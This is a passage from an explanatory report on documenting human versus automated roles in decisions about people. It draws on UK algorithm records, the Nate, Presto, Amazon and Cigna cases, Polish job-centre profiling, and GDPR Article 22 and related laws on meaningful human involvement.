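Two fields in this record also conflict. Under "Appeals and review", DWP writes that a human makes all payment decisions. Under "Model performance", it compares delays with those for requests "that are approved automatically". Perhaps DWP means that a human makes every decision on a referred request, or that some other program approves requests. Either way, a claimant can't tell from this record whether a person looked at their request.

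### What the registers leave out

Public registers of such records have spread quickly since Amsterdam and Helsinki launched theirs in September 2020. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) cites one count of 69 active repositories worldwide by 2024 and another count of 34 in the EU. The UK had published over 70 records by mid-2025, according to the government's roadmap page *Working in the open*. These totals measure how widely governments publish, but not whether the entries include the time and results of review.

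Some systems are missing from the public record. Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, found that two AI tools in the Home Office's asylum work were absent from the UK repository, although one was in full use by July 2025 and the other by April 2026. Central government bodies must publish a record or show how they plan to. But if a department admits during a spending review that it can't meet this commitment, its funding request is not automatically rejected, according to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025). In the EU, high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section of the official database that the public can't see.

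Departments may also withhold individual fields. DWP withholds 17 in the Advances record under the section of the Freedom of Information Act that protects law enforcement. Some of this is reasonable, since a list of the model's inputs could help fraudsters. The number of requests an employee handles in a day seems less useful to them, but the form doesn't ask for it.

### The design and the log

Even a complete record of how work is divided between people and software describes only the design. A description of Robodebt's design would have looked acceptable, because it made staff responsible for validating the notices. A *case log*, the entries the system makes as each case passes through it, shows what people and software actually did.

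Practice stops matching the design for ordinary reasons. If two of the agency's four officers are away in August, each claim gets less than two minutes, but nobody edits the record to reflect a holiday rota. A manager moves the threshold, or the provider updates the model. Officers find shortcuts that the designer didn't foresee, much as Dekker and Woods would expect. The person who writes the record may also have little direct contact with the work, since under the UK guidance a lead official collects the answers from other teams.

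Published descriptions can lag behind an organisation's own findings too. In a fairness assessment of July 2025, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP announced that it would retrain the Advances model. In the record it published five months later, DWP explained only in general terms when retraining happens and called the model "an effective fraud prevention control", whereas Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reported DWP's admission that the tool "is not working as effectively as we would expect".

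To compare the actual division of work with the planned one, an auditor needs to reconstruct individual cases. This requires a chain of records, which Darapaneni and colleagues call "decision–action lineage", from the source data through the recommendation, decision and action to the effect. The chain for the cleaner's claim might look like this.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 4 May, 09:12 | Software version 4.2 fetches the tax record: March, €2,000 |
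| 4 May, 09:12 | Score 78, threshold 70; screen text "Refuse: income above limit" |
| 6 May, 14:31:05 | Officer 3 opens the claim |
| 6 May, 14:31:40 | Officer 3 selects "Refuse"; no documents opened, no payslips requested, no reason entered |
| 6 May, 14:32 | Software sends the letter and closes the payment file |
| 20 July, 11:05 | Appeals officer grants the benefit; reason "late wages" |

The officer had the claim open for 35 seconds, which proves little on its own because some claims are obvious. From 10,000 such entries, the auditor can work out the median time, the share of refusals in which nobody opened a document, and whether officers change fewer recommendations late in the day. Without the software version and threshold, nobody can tell whether a change in the figures came from the officers or from an update. The screen text shows what information the officer had at the time, which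 the auditor can't recover from today's screen.

Logs also have limits. A claim may stay open for ten minutes while the officer is doing something else, and officers who know that managers count opened documents may open them without reading them. A log alone also can't show whether the refusal was right, which takes an appeal or a fresh check.

Detailed logs also accumulate sensitive data. DWP says it limits logging in the medical tool for this reason, since claimants might type anything into the box. It raised the logging level for a few hours to collect test data, then lowered it. When DWP published the record, it had still not done a planned check of live matches, because operations staff "seem to be content with the current accuracy". Yet it reports a monthly accuracy figure in the same record without explaining how it obtains it. DWP could calculate an override rate without storing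 the claimant's words by logging only the code that the software suggested and the code that the agent confirmed.

The law requires less than the cleaner's log contains. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but only the logs of certain biometric systems must identify the people who verified the results. Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, which would cover the cleaner's eleven weeks. In Britain, a private member's bill would require public authorities to generate logs automatically and ensure that decision-makers can challenge a system's output. It passed the House of Lords in February 2025 but had not reached the Commons by January 2026, according to Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils.

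### Paperwork for its own sake

Critics of such requirements worry that documentation becomes a compliance exercise, where staff learn which answers satisfy the form and keep working as before. Much of the evidence above supports them. Canada's yes/no questions reward a "yes", and a department can fill in the UK's "Human review" field with a sentence about trained staff. Computer Weekly reported that, according to the UK records, trained staff make the final decision in every case where civil servants use these tools to decide faster. The UK record for Advances, however, lists "N/A" under "Required training".

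A poor record can also do harm by reassuring people who might otherwise investigate. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, looked into the Advances model. The assurances listed in IMA (2026) include DWP's publication of an ATRS record. Courts may also give weight to paperwork. Shoosmiths describes an Austrian ruling that treated record keeping as one sign that a process was not solely automated. An organisation therefore has a reason to document human involvement whether or not that involvement improves decisions.

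Defenders of documentation reply that writing a record makes a team think. The UK guidance recommends completing one even when the department can't publish it, as a way to work through risks and accountabilities. This is plausible, but the same guidance estimates that most teams need only three to five hours once they have the information, which is little time to discover a problem such as officers lacking payslips.

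A stronger reply is that outsiders can check a specific record for contradictions. Anyone can see that DWP's two statements about automatic approval conflict because DWP published both, but nobody could find such a conflict in a statement as vague as "there will always be a human intervention".

This defence works only for records with specific, measured contents, so much of the critics' objection stands. An agency that must publish its override rate may also be tempted to raise it by encouraging officers to change more recommendations, whether or not they were wrong. Publishing the catch rate and the wrongful override rate beside it would expose this, but the agency would have to pay specialists to re-check claims every few months, which costs far more than filling in a form.

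## False descriptions of who does the work

A record of how people and software divide the work is useful only if it is true. Some companies have sold a product as automated while hidden staff did the work. Other organisations have put a person's name on decisions that software had in effect already made. A company may hide its staff because investors will pay more for software than for a call centre, since software can serve ten times as many customers without ten times as many staff. An insurer or a public office may need a person to sign because the law requires it or because a signature reassures the people affected.

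### Sold as automated

Albert Saniger founded the start-up Nate in 2018 to build a shopping app. A user could tap "buy" for a pair of trainers on any retailer's website, and Nate promised that AI would choose the size, enter the address and complete the order. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand, and that the app's real automation rate was "effectively zero percent".

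According to the *Complaint* (2025) that opened a parallel civil case by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an employee of one investor had tried to check by buying something through the app. The purchase went through, and the employee asked how often a human had to get involved. Saniger replied in February 2020 that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders at that point. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

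These are allegations, and the prosecutors stress that Saniger is presumed innocent. Nate can't reply because the company dissolved in January 2023. The prosecutors say that while it was running, Saniger justified withholding the automation figures by calling them a trade secret.

The test purchase failed as a check because a completed order looks the same to the buyer whether a person or software entered it. Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses, so that workers could complete investors' orders promptly. Nate had an internal dashboard of the automation rate that would have exposed the manual work, but Saniger allegedly restricted who could open it. An investor would have learned more from that dashboard, or from the log of a hundred random orders, than from any number of test purchases.

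Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, published a rate, but it left out most of the people involved. Its product, Presto Voice, took orders at drive-through restaurants. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how the first version of Presto's own technology worked. Software turned the customer's speech into text, agents in countries such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order, and software read the confirmation back to the customer.

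Presto reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but it counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. If staff step in on five orders out of a hundred and agents abroad enter all hundred orders, the non-intervention rate is 95% and the automation rate is zero. Some executives saw the problem, and one complained in January 2023 that the AI was doing "NONE of the work".

Presto corrected its account only after it learned of the SEC's investigation, and then in stages. In October 2023 it disclosed that off-site agents entered and corrected orders, but not how often. In November it said that more than 70% of orders needed an agent. A month later it explained that this figure came from the few restaurants testing a newer version, and that agents handled 100% of orders at most of the others. Even by Presto's own narrow definition, the average non-intervention rate turned out to be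 85%. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. A record of everyone who acts on an order, wherever they work, would have shown immediately that the claim was false.

### The dispute over Just Walk Out

The facts about Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops are much less clear. Shoppers take what they want and leave, and cameras and shelf sensors work out the bill. The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* revisits the publication's earlier report that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on the system in mid-2022. They labelled images and videos to train the software, and double-checked some transactions. The story had changed by the time it spread widely about a year later. Pixel Envy's *Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Technology Is an Illusion* quotes a Gizmodo passage that says the cashiers were simply moved off-site, where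 they "watched you as you shopped".

Amazon said reports of reviewers watching remotely were untrue, and that its staff label data, as they would for most AI systems, and don't watch live video to produce receipts. This is a better reply to Gizmodo's version of the story than to the original. The Information notes that Amazon disputed the exact number of staff but acknowledged that they validate some transactions.

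The real dispute is over how many transactions people review. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, citing The Information, reports about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50. Amazon says that figure is inaccurate. In Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon's checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review*, a spokesperson says people review only "a small minority of shopping visits", when the software can't determine with complete confidence what someone bought.

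Part of the gap could come from what each side counts. Seven hundred reviews per 1,000 sales could mean fewer than 700 reviewed sales, because one confusing visit might need several reviews. Some reviews may have helped train the software without affecting anyone's bill. The system may also have improved between 2022 and 2024. But Amazon's published reply doesn't include a figure, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

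The arrangement Amazon describes is ordinary selective routing, and there is nothing wrong with it. The dispute lasted because "a small minority" could mean 2% or 30%. A public record of the share of receipts that a person checked before the customer paid would have settled it.

### Signed by a doctor

In many US states, a doctor employed by a health insurer must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum found from internal documents of the insurer Cigna that its doctors had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

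Cigna's PXDX system compares the test or treatment on a claim with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepts it. If they don't match, the system marks the claim for denial and a doctor signs the denial. According to former employees, the doctors signed in batches without opening patient files. One former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took about ten seconds.

If the former employees are right, the 1.2 seconds is therefore the time taken to sign a batch divided by the number of claims in it, and doctors spent no time on any one patient's file. At that rate, all 300,000 denials would have taken doctors about 100 hours. Dashboards from early 2022 show that Cigna allowed four minutes for a decision on whether to approve a treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. At four minutes each, the same denials would have taken 20,000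 hours, or two months' work for nearly 60 doctors at 40 hours a week. The comparison is rough because advance approvals usually concern more expensive care, but that difference can't explain such a large gap.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and it denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody is denied care. Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. Its account of approvals may well be true, since it can use the same list to approve claims that match and reject those that don't. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews the PXDX claims.

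Managers made the real decisions earlier, when they chose what went on the list. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test. Its officials estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. After they added it, those claims were set to be rejected before any doctor had clicked on anything.

None of this shows how many denials were wrong. Muney defends the list by saying it picks out claims Cigna had a right to refuse. A fixed rule can apply a policy correctly without a doctor, but it can't detect when the policy doesn't fit the patient. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test as not "medically necessary", although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on the grounds that van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months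 after the blood was drawn, an outside reviewer found the test justified. Few patients reach an outside review, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

A doctor's signature on van Terheyden's letter implied that a doctor had considered his case. Like Nate, Cigna already kept records that undermined this impression. Its monthly scorecards showed how many PXDX claims each doctor had cleared, and one doctor cleared 121,000 in January and February 2022. Anyone who saw that number next to the signature would have understood how little review the signature represented. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law.

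### Poland's job centres

Clerks at Polish job centres, unlike Cigna's doctors, met the people affected. From 2014, software at the job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. It used 24 pieces of information about each person, some from an interview. According to the civil-society yearbook GISWatch, each answer was worth 0 to 8 points, and the total decided the profile. About 30% of people were put in the third profile, and job centres offered them little in practice.

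The clerk could accept or refuse the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics in which clerks overrode just under 1 in 100. Mostly they lacked time to consider the result, and some feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned their decision. The rules also made it difficult to change someone's category, according to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work. The 99% acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that clerks agreed with the software or that it was nearly always right.

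The override rate may still understate how much clerks influenced the results. When an unemployed person described their main obstacle to finding work, the clerk had to pick one of 22 set answers, and the choice affected the score. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have chosen a different answer and then accepted the result, which would not have counted as an override. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer effectively decided, while in others its result was only one part of a broader assessment.

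The ministry maintained that the tool was advisory and staff had the last word. It also wanted nearly 350 local offices to decide more uniformly, and each override worked against that aim. After an audit found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the Constitutional Court ruled against it in 2018, the government agreed to abolish it by December 2019. The court held that parliament, not the government, should have laid down which data the tool could use, an objection unrelated to the clerks.

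Here somebody did measure the override rate, and it pointed to the problem. But a full record would also have needed to state how long clerks had for each person and what happened to those who disagreed with the computer. The unemployed had no right to demand human intervention or to learn how the scoring worked, and the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, had to go to court during its effort to obtain the interview questions and scoring rules. (Whether such a decision counts in law as automated is a separate matter, which drivers deactivated by Uber have since tested in court.)

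### Graders who used AI

OpenAI pays thousands of contractors to help improve its models, some of whom read and rate ChatGPT's answers. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several lost their jobs for having AI do this work. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but nobody has published a count. Mercor, a company that supplied some of the contractors, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

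These contractors are labellers, like the woman who marked old claims for the benefits agency. They can't stop a bad answer from reaching a user, but their ratings shape later answers. If a contractor asks a chatbot for the rating, machine output shapes those answers in place of the human judgement the rating was meant to supply.

Here the workers automated the process themselves, against the rules, whereas at Cigna the organisation did it. The official description still accurately stated what was supposed to happen, so a record of the design would not have exposed the automation. A log might have helped a little, since supervisors treat very fast work as one sign of AI use, along with repetitive wording and too many dashes. An internal document forbids supervisors to use AI detection software, which it calls unreliable, or to tell workers why they are suspected, because the workers could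 then hide the signs better.

*AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) argues that, given enough work, even people hired to check AI outputs will use AI to do it. Workload may be part of the explanation, but the dismissed contractor whom Cox interviewed talked about needing "a little boost" and finding no joy in the work. Another contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Those ratings were just as useless, although no AI was involved. Proof that a person did the grading would therefore not show that they exercised any judgement.

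### Humanwashing

*Humanwashing* takes its title from greenwashing and uses the term for language that mentions the people involved in a system to present it in the best possible light. It mainly criticizes the phrase "human in the loop". The phrase comes from control loops, which return to their starting point, but most systems that make decisions about people have no return path. For instance, the cleaner's income data came from the tax office and the refusal went to her, but nothing went back to correct the record.

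The paper's more important complaint is that the image reduces many design choices to whether a person is in the loop. It leaves out whether the person sees the machine's suggestion before or after forming their own view, how much the person's tasks overlap with the machine's, and whether the person has information the machine lacks. Cigna's doctors and a benefits officer with a stack of payslips would both be "in the loop", but only the officer could find information the software lacked.

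The paper recommends asking whether the person contributes to training the system or to its decisions. If they contribute to decisions, it recommends asking what effect they have and what evidence there is for it. If they have no evident effect, claiming that a human is involved is probably humanwashing. OpenAI's graders contribute to training, where the paper accepts that a loop exists but warns that it isn't designed to provide oversight. Cigna fails the test because nobody has produced evidence that its doctors changed any PXDX outcomes. Poland comes close to failing, with the reservation about the 22 answers.

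The test is harsh on a small office that has never measured its reviewers, because the reviewers may be catching errors that nobody counts. It is fairer to a large insurer that tracks its doctors' output every month and could easily track their overrides too.

However, the paper probably attributes too much to the metaphor. The doctor's signature alone made Van Terheyden's letter look like the result of a medical review, and would have done so even if nobody had ever coined the phrase. The phrase can hide how much work people do as well as how little. In January 2022, a Presto executive assured a colleague that accuracy was not a major concern with "HITL", short for humans in the loop. In the version that Presto launched that September, those humans entered every order.

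## When the law counts a decision as solely automated

Organisations in the EU have a legal as well as a commercial reason to say that a person makes their decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since May 2018, restricts *solely automated decisions*, which are decisions about people made without meaningful human involvement. An organisation that makes such decisions needs a specific legal ground and must give the people affected extra rights. If its staff really make the decisions, those duties don't apply, but the rest of the GDPR still does.

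### The conditions in Article 22

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right to be spared decisions that rest "solely on automated processing" and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, such as their health or reliability. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice divided this test into three conditions, all of which must hold.

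The rule applies only to decisions. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the court reads it broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. At the benefits agency, refusing the cleaner was plainly a decision, and her score of 78 might be one too.

The decision must also rest solely on automated processing, and most of the disputes are about this condition. If it were read literally, a single click by an officer would take the refusal outside the article. Regulators and courts therefore look at what the officer contributed.

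Finally, the decision must have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. EU guidance from 2018 lists the denial of housing benefit as a legal effect, so the decision to refuse the cleaner qualifies. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as another example.

When all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The court calls this a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, face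 stricter limits.

The agency has no contract with the cleaner, and her consent would hardly be free, since she needs the money for rent. The agency therefore needs a law that authorises automated refusals. Otherwise, a refusal that the software issues with no human involvement is unlawful even if her income is too high, because Article 22 regulates how an organisation reaches a decision, not whether the decision is right.

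### From "sole basis" to fabricated involvement

The rule comes from France, where the data protection law of January 1978 prohibited courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the *sole* basis of a decision. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive adopted this more lenient rule for all member states, but limited it to processing that evaluates personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work.

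The European Commission explained in 1992 that a computer's result can look so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility. This describes automation bias well. But the Commission was worried about people who defer to the computer, and a rule about decisions based *solely* on automated processing applies most clearly when there is no human decision-maker.

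The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators, tried to close this gap in its 2018 guidance. It wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight counts only if the person responsible for it has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

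Courts don't have to follow this guidance, but its three elements of authority, competence and information reappear in most later attempts to define meaningful involvement.

### When the score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA ruling, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA compares people with others who share their characteristics to calculate how likely they are to repay a loan. After a lender refused a woman known as OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind its negative assessment. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions.

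The CJEU rejected this defence. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score almost always leads banks to refuse a loan. The judges concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating that score is itself a decision under Article 22.

The judges were mainly concerned about a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score. The bank might have to, but it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. OQ would then be unable to get the information she had a right to.

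The court judged whether the decision was *solely* automated by looking only at SCHUFA's scoring, which obviously was. It never examined whether a bank employee had reviewed the application. It considered how strongly the bank relied on the score only under the condition about significant effects. A company can therefore no longer rely on simply having a person sign at the end, because that person may follow the score almost every time.

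How far this goes is uncertain. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, found it "less clear" that a score can be a decision, and noted that the court relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. The judges also didn't specify how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. Suppose one bank employee studies every file and agrees with the score 98% of the time because it is usually right, while another follows it 98% of the time without ever opening a file. A national court could still find that the first employee doesn't draw strongly on the score, but to prove it the bank would need better records than an override rate, which is the same for both employees.

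The ruling also doesn't fit the benefits agency's case exactly, because the agency runs the scoring software itself. The cleaner can ask one organisation about both the score and the refusal, so the loophole doesn't arise. A court might therefore treat the score of 78 as a preparatory step and ask whether the officer's involvement was meaningful. The SCHUFA reasoning would apply much more directly if an outside company calculated the score and sent it to the agency.

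Authorities have since acted on automated credit scores in other cases. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Austria's data protection authority ruled certain automated scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and two months later a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual calculations.

### Uber with and without reviewers

Two Dutch cases against Uber show the difference between having no reviewer and having one who changes little. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined the company €824,990,000. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, and the French regulator, the CNIL, worked on it with the AP. The CNIL's statement *Automated decisions* (2026) says the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber deactivated certain accounts. Uber had temporarily suspended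 drivers for suspected fraud and had temporarily or permanently deactivated others for low customer ratings.

PPC Land reports that the conduct lasted from 2018 to 2022 and that, according to the AP, Uber has since stopped it. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, less than half of the 4% maximum.

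Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. According to a news report carried by Euronext, Uber says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. The length of a suspension bears on how significant its effect was, though even a short one costs a driver income, and it doesn't show that anyone reviewed the suspension. The claim about permanent deactivations directly challenges the AP's finding on low ratings. If the courts accept that claim, that part of the finding fails, but the part about temporary deactivations remains.

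Uber permanently deactivated several drivers for alleged fraud and said that a specialist team had investigated them. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this account and found that the decisions were not solely automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It held that the human intervention had been little more than a symbolic act, partly because Uber had not sufficiently shown what its staff contributed and had not heard the drivers before deciding.

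The appeal court's reasoning is more useful to an organisation that already employs reviewers. An official can tell from a system's design that no person is involved, but a court needs evidence about the individual case to tell a real investigation from a symbolic one. Uber could have produced such evidence if its staff had recorded what they checked, what they asked the driver and why they agreed with the software. The two Dutch courts heard about the same team but reached opposite conclusions, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the quality of that evidence.

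In March 2025 the AP also put draft guidance on meaningful human intervention out for consultation. Its central demand, as PPC Land summarises it, is that assessors must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when the case calls for it. Authority alone isn't enough, so an officer who has an override button but never presses it, even for the cleaner's late wages, doesn't meet the standard. The draft groups its advice under people, technology and design, process, and governance, so it treats a confusing screen or an impossible workload as a problem for the organisation as well as the officer.

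### Britain's version

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced the old Article 22. The test is now in the legislation itself. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

Article 22B relaxes the prohibition, so organisations may generally take solely automated decisions with significant effects unless they use sensitive data or rely on a legal ground called "recognised legitimate interest". Under Article 22C, they must tell people about such decisions, let them comment and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Article 22D allows ministers to decide by regulation whether certain kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. A minister could use this power to settle a difficult case or to approve a fairly weak form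 of review.

The ICO, the data protection regulator, explains how it would apply the test in draft guidance of 31 March 2026, which was still a draft in June. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) ("ADM" is short for automated decision-making) lists five criteria. The person should:

1. review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence the outcome;
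3. have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
4. have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks; and
5. take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions get no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, because it happens before the system decides about anyone, and neither does entering the data. Only the officer at stage 5 could therefore make the refusal of the cleaner's claim a human decision in the ICO's sense. The labeller, the rule designer and the data entry clerk all influenced the refusal, but their work doesn't count, and the appeals officer sees the claim only after the decision has been made.

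The draft is less convincing on fixed rules. In the ICO's view, a system that only applies a simple rule set by a person isn't making a decision of its own. Its example is a shop that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. The benefits agency could make the same argument if it replaced its score with software that refuses everyone whose income in a single month is above the €1,200 limit. The cleaner would get the same wrong letter, for the same reason, and perhaps lose the protection. The 2018 EU guidance is stricter, because it treats speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as automated decisions even if they involve no profiling.

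It is also hard to see why a person who sets a rule in advance makes the decision in the card example, when people who design a system in advance don't count as involved. Presumably the ICO means that a simple rule leaves nothing to evaluate. That reasoning works for payment cards but works badly for income, because someone has to decide which month's income to use and whether the record is right.

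### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO has also examined how employers use automated recruitment tools, which analyse candidates' written answers or test results and score how well they fit the job. *Meaningful human involvement*, which the ICO published in 2026, reports that most employers described these tools as decision support because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates. But the evidence suggested that employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

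In one case study, a manager sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager has been trained to review every candidate, but in practice concentrates on the green ones, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Although a person clicked the button, the ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated because the manager barely considers those candidates.

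One recruitment round can therefore contain both kinds of decision. If 1,000 people apply and the manager properly considers 150 of them, the other 850 may have received solely automated decisions. Those 850 mostly have the worst scores, so they are the most likely to suffer from a scoring mistake. The manager's average time per application would not show this difference in treatment.

The ICO's evidence comes from employers' accounts and processes, and its report doesn't estimate how many candidates the scores wrongly rejected. The report cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company with an interest in the market, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals acknowledged that they automated rejections entirely.

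Employers can either make sure that a person meaningfully considers every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards in Article 22C. The second option would be much harder under the EU rule, because the decision would first have to fall under one of the three exceptions.

In the EU, a finding of sole automation can make a whole process unlawful, so organisations have a strong reason to exaggerate the human role by adding someone who signs off on decisions. Organisations in Britain have less to lose by accurately describing a decision as solely automated. The drawback of the British approach is that a rejected candidate may lawfully get no human consideration unless they ask for it, and some people will never ask, just as some claimants never appeal.

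### California defines the reviewer

California's privacy regulator approved its own rules on automated decisions in 2025. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. Businesses that already use the technology for such decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. Businesses will have to notify people before using the technology, explain its logic on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out.

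These duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Similar requirements appear in all three places, but only California puts the full list in binding rules.

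| What the person needs | 2018 EU guidance | ICO draft | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter it | Can make or change it |
| Competence | Competent to change the decision | Trained in the system's logic, limits and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Information | Considers all relevant data | Takes the relevant data and factors into account | Analyses the output and other relevant information |
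| Time per case | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |

All three share the weakness in the last row. An agency could give its officers authority, training and access to every document, but only 50 seconds per claim. A regulator could argue that nobody can consider all the relevant data in that time, but would have to prove this for that type of claim.

California also dropped a test that resembled the one in the SCHUFA ruling. Earlier drafts covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example when its output is a key factor, but the final rules don't. If a loan officer reads and thinks about both the score and the application, then refuses almost everyone with a low score, the score itself may be the decision in the EU because the officer draws strongly on it. In California, the officer's analysis is enough to take the tool outside the rules.

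The California approach gives a business a reason to hire reviewers who actually read files, because doing so lets it avoid the duties. The EU approach protects an applicant from a reviewer who reads the file but trusts the score too much. The EU approach is better for people whose main risk is automation bias, at least if courts look closely at how reviewers behave.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

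In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The draft replaced the opening statement of a person's right with a list of the circumstances in which an organisation may take solely automated decisions, keeping the same three exceptions. Since the CJEU already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions, the new wording might have changed the law less than it seemed to.

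The proposed change to the contract exception matters more. Under the 2018 guidance, automation isn't "necessary" for a contract if the organisation could achieve the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. A lender with enough staff to assess applications might struggle to pass that test. The Commission wanted to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary even if a person could have taken it.

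National governments restored the right but accepted much of the clarification. The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions. It also explains that the contract exception should not require automation to be the only way to take the decision. The May compromise text by the Council of the EU (2026) again framed the article as a person's right and kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

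PPC Land argues that the analysis of Uber's deactivations would have been different if the Commission's text had been in force, which is plausible because Uber has contracts with its drivers. But Uber would still have needed to show that automatic deactivation was necessary for those contracts, and to give drivers the required safeguards. The new contract exception would change nothing for the benefits agency.

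The proposal isn't law yet. The Council, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations between the institutions can't start until the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Parliament should have one in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The package will therefore miss the end-of-2026 deadline that EU leaders set in March (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

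None of these drafts defines "solely". Even if the proposal passes, courts will have to decide whether a particular officer's involvement was meaningful. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties of human oversight for high-risk systems, but complying with them doesn't by itself remove a decision from Article 22's scope.

### Three arrangements at the benefits agency

The benefits agency could organise its 10,000 monthly claims in several ways, and the rules treat them quite differently.

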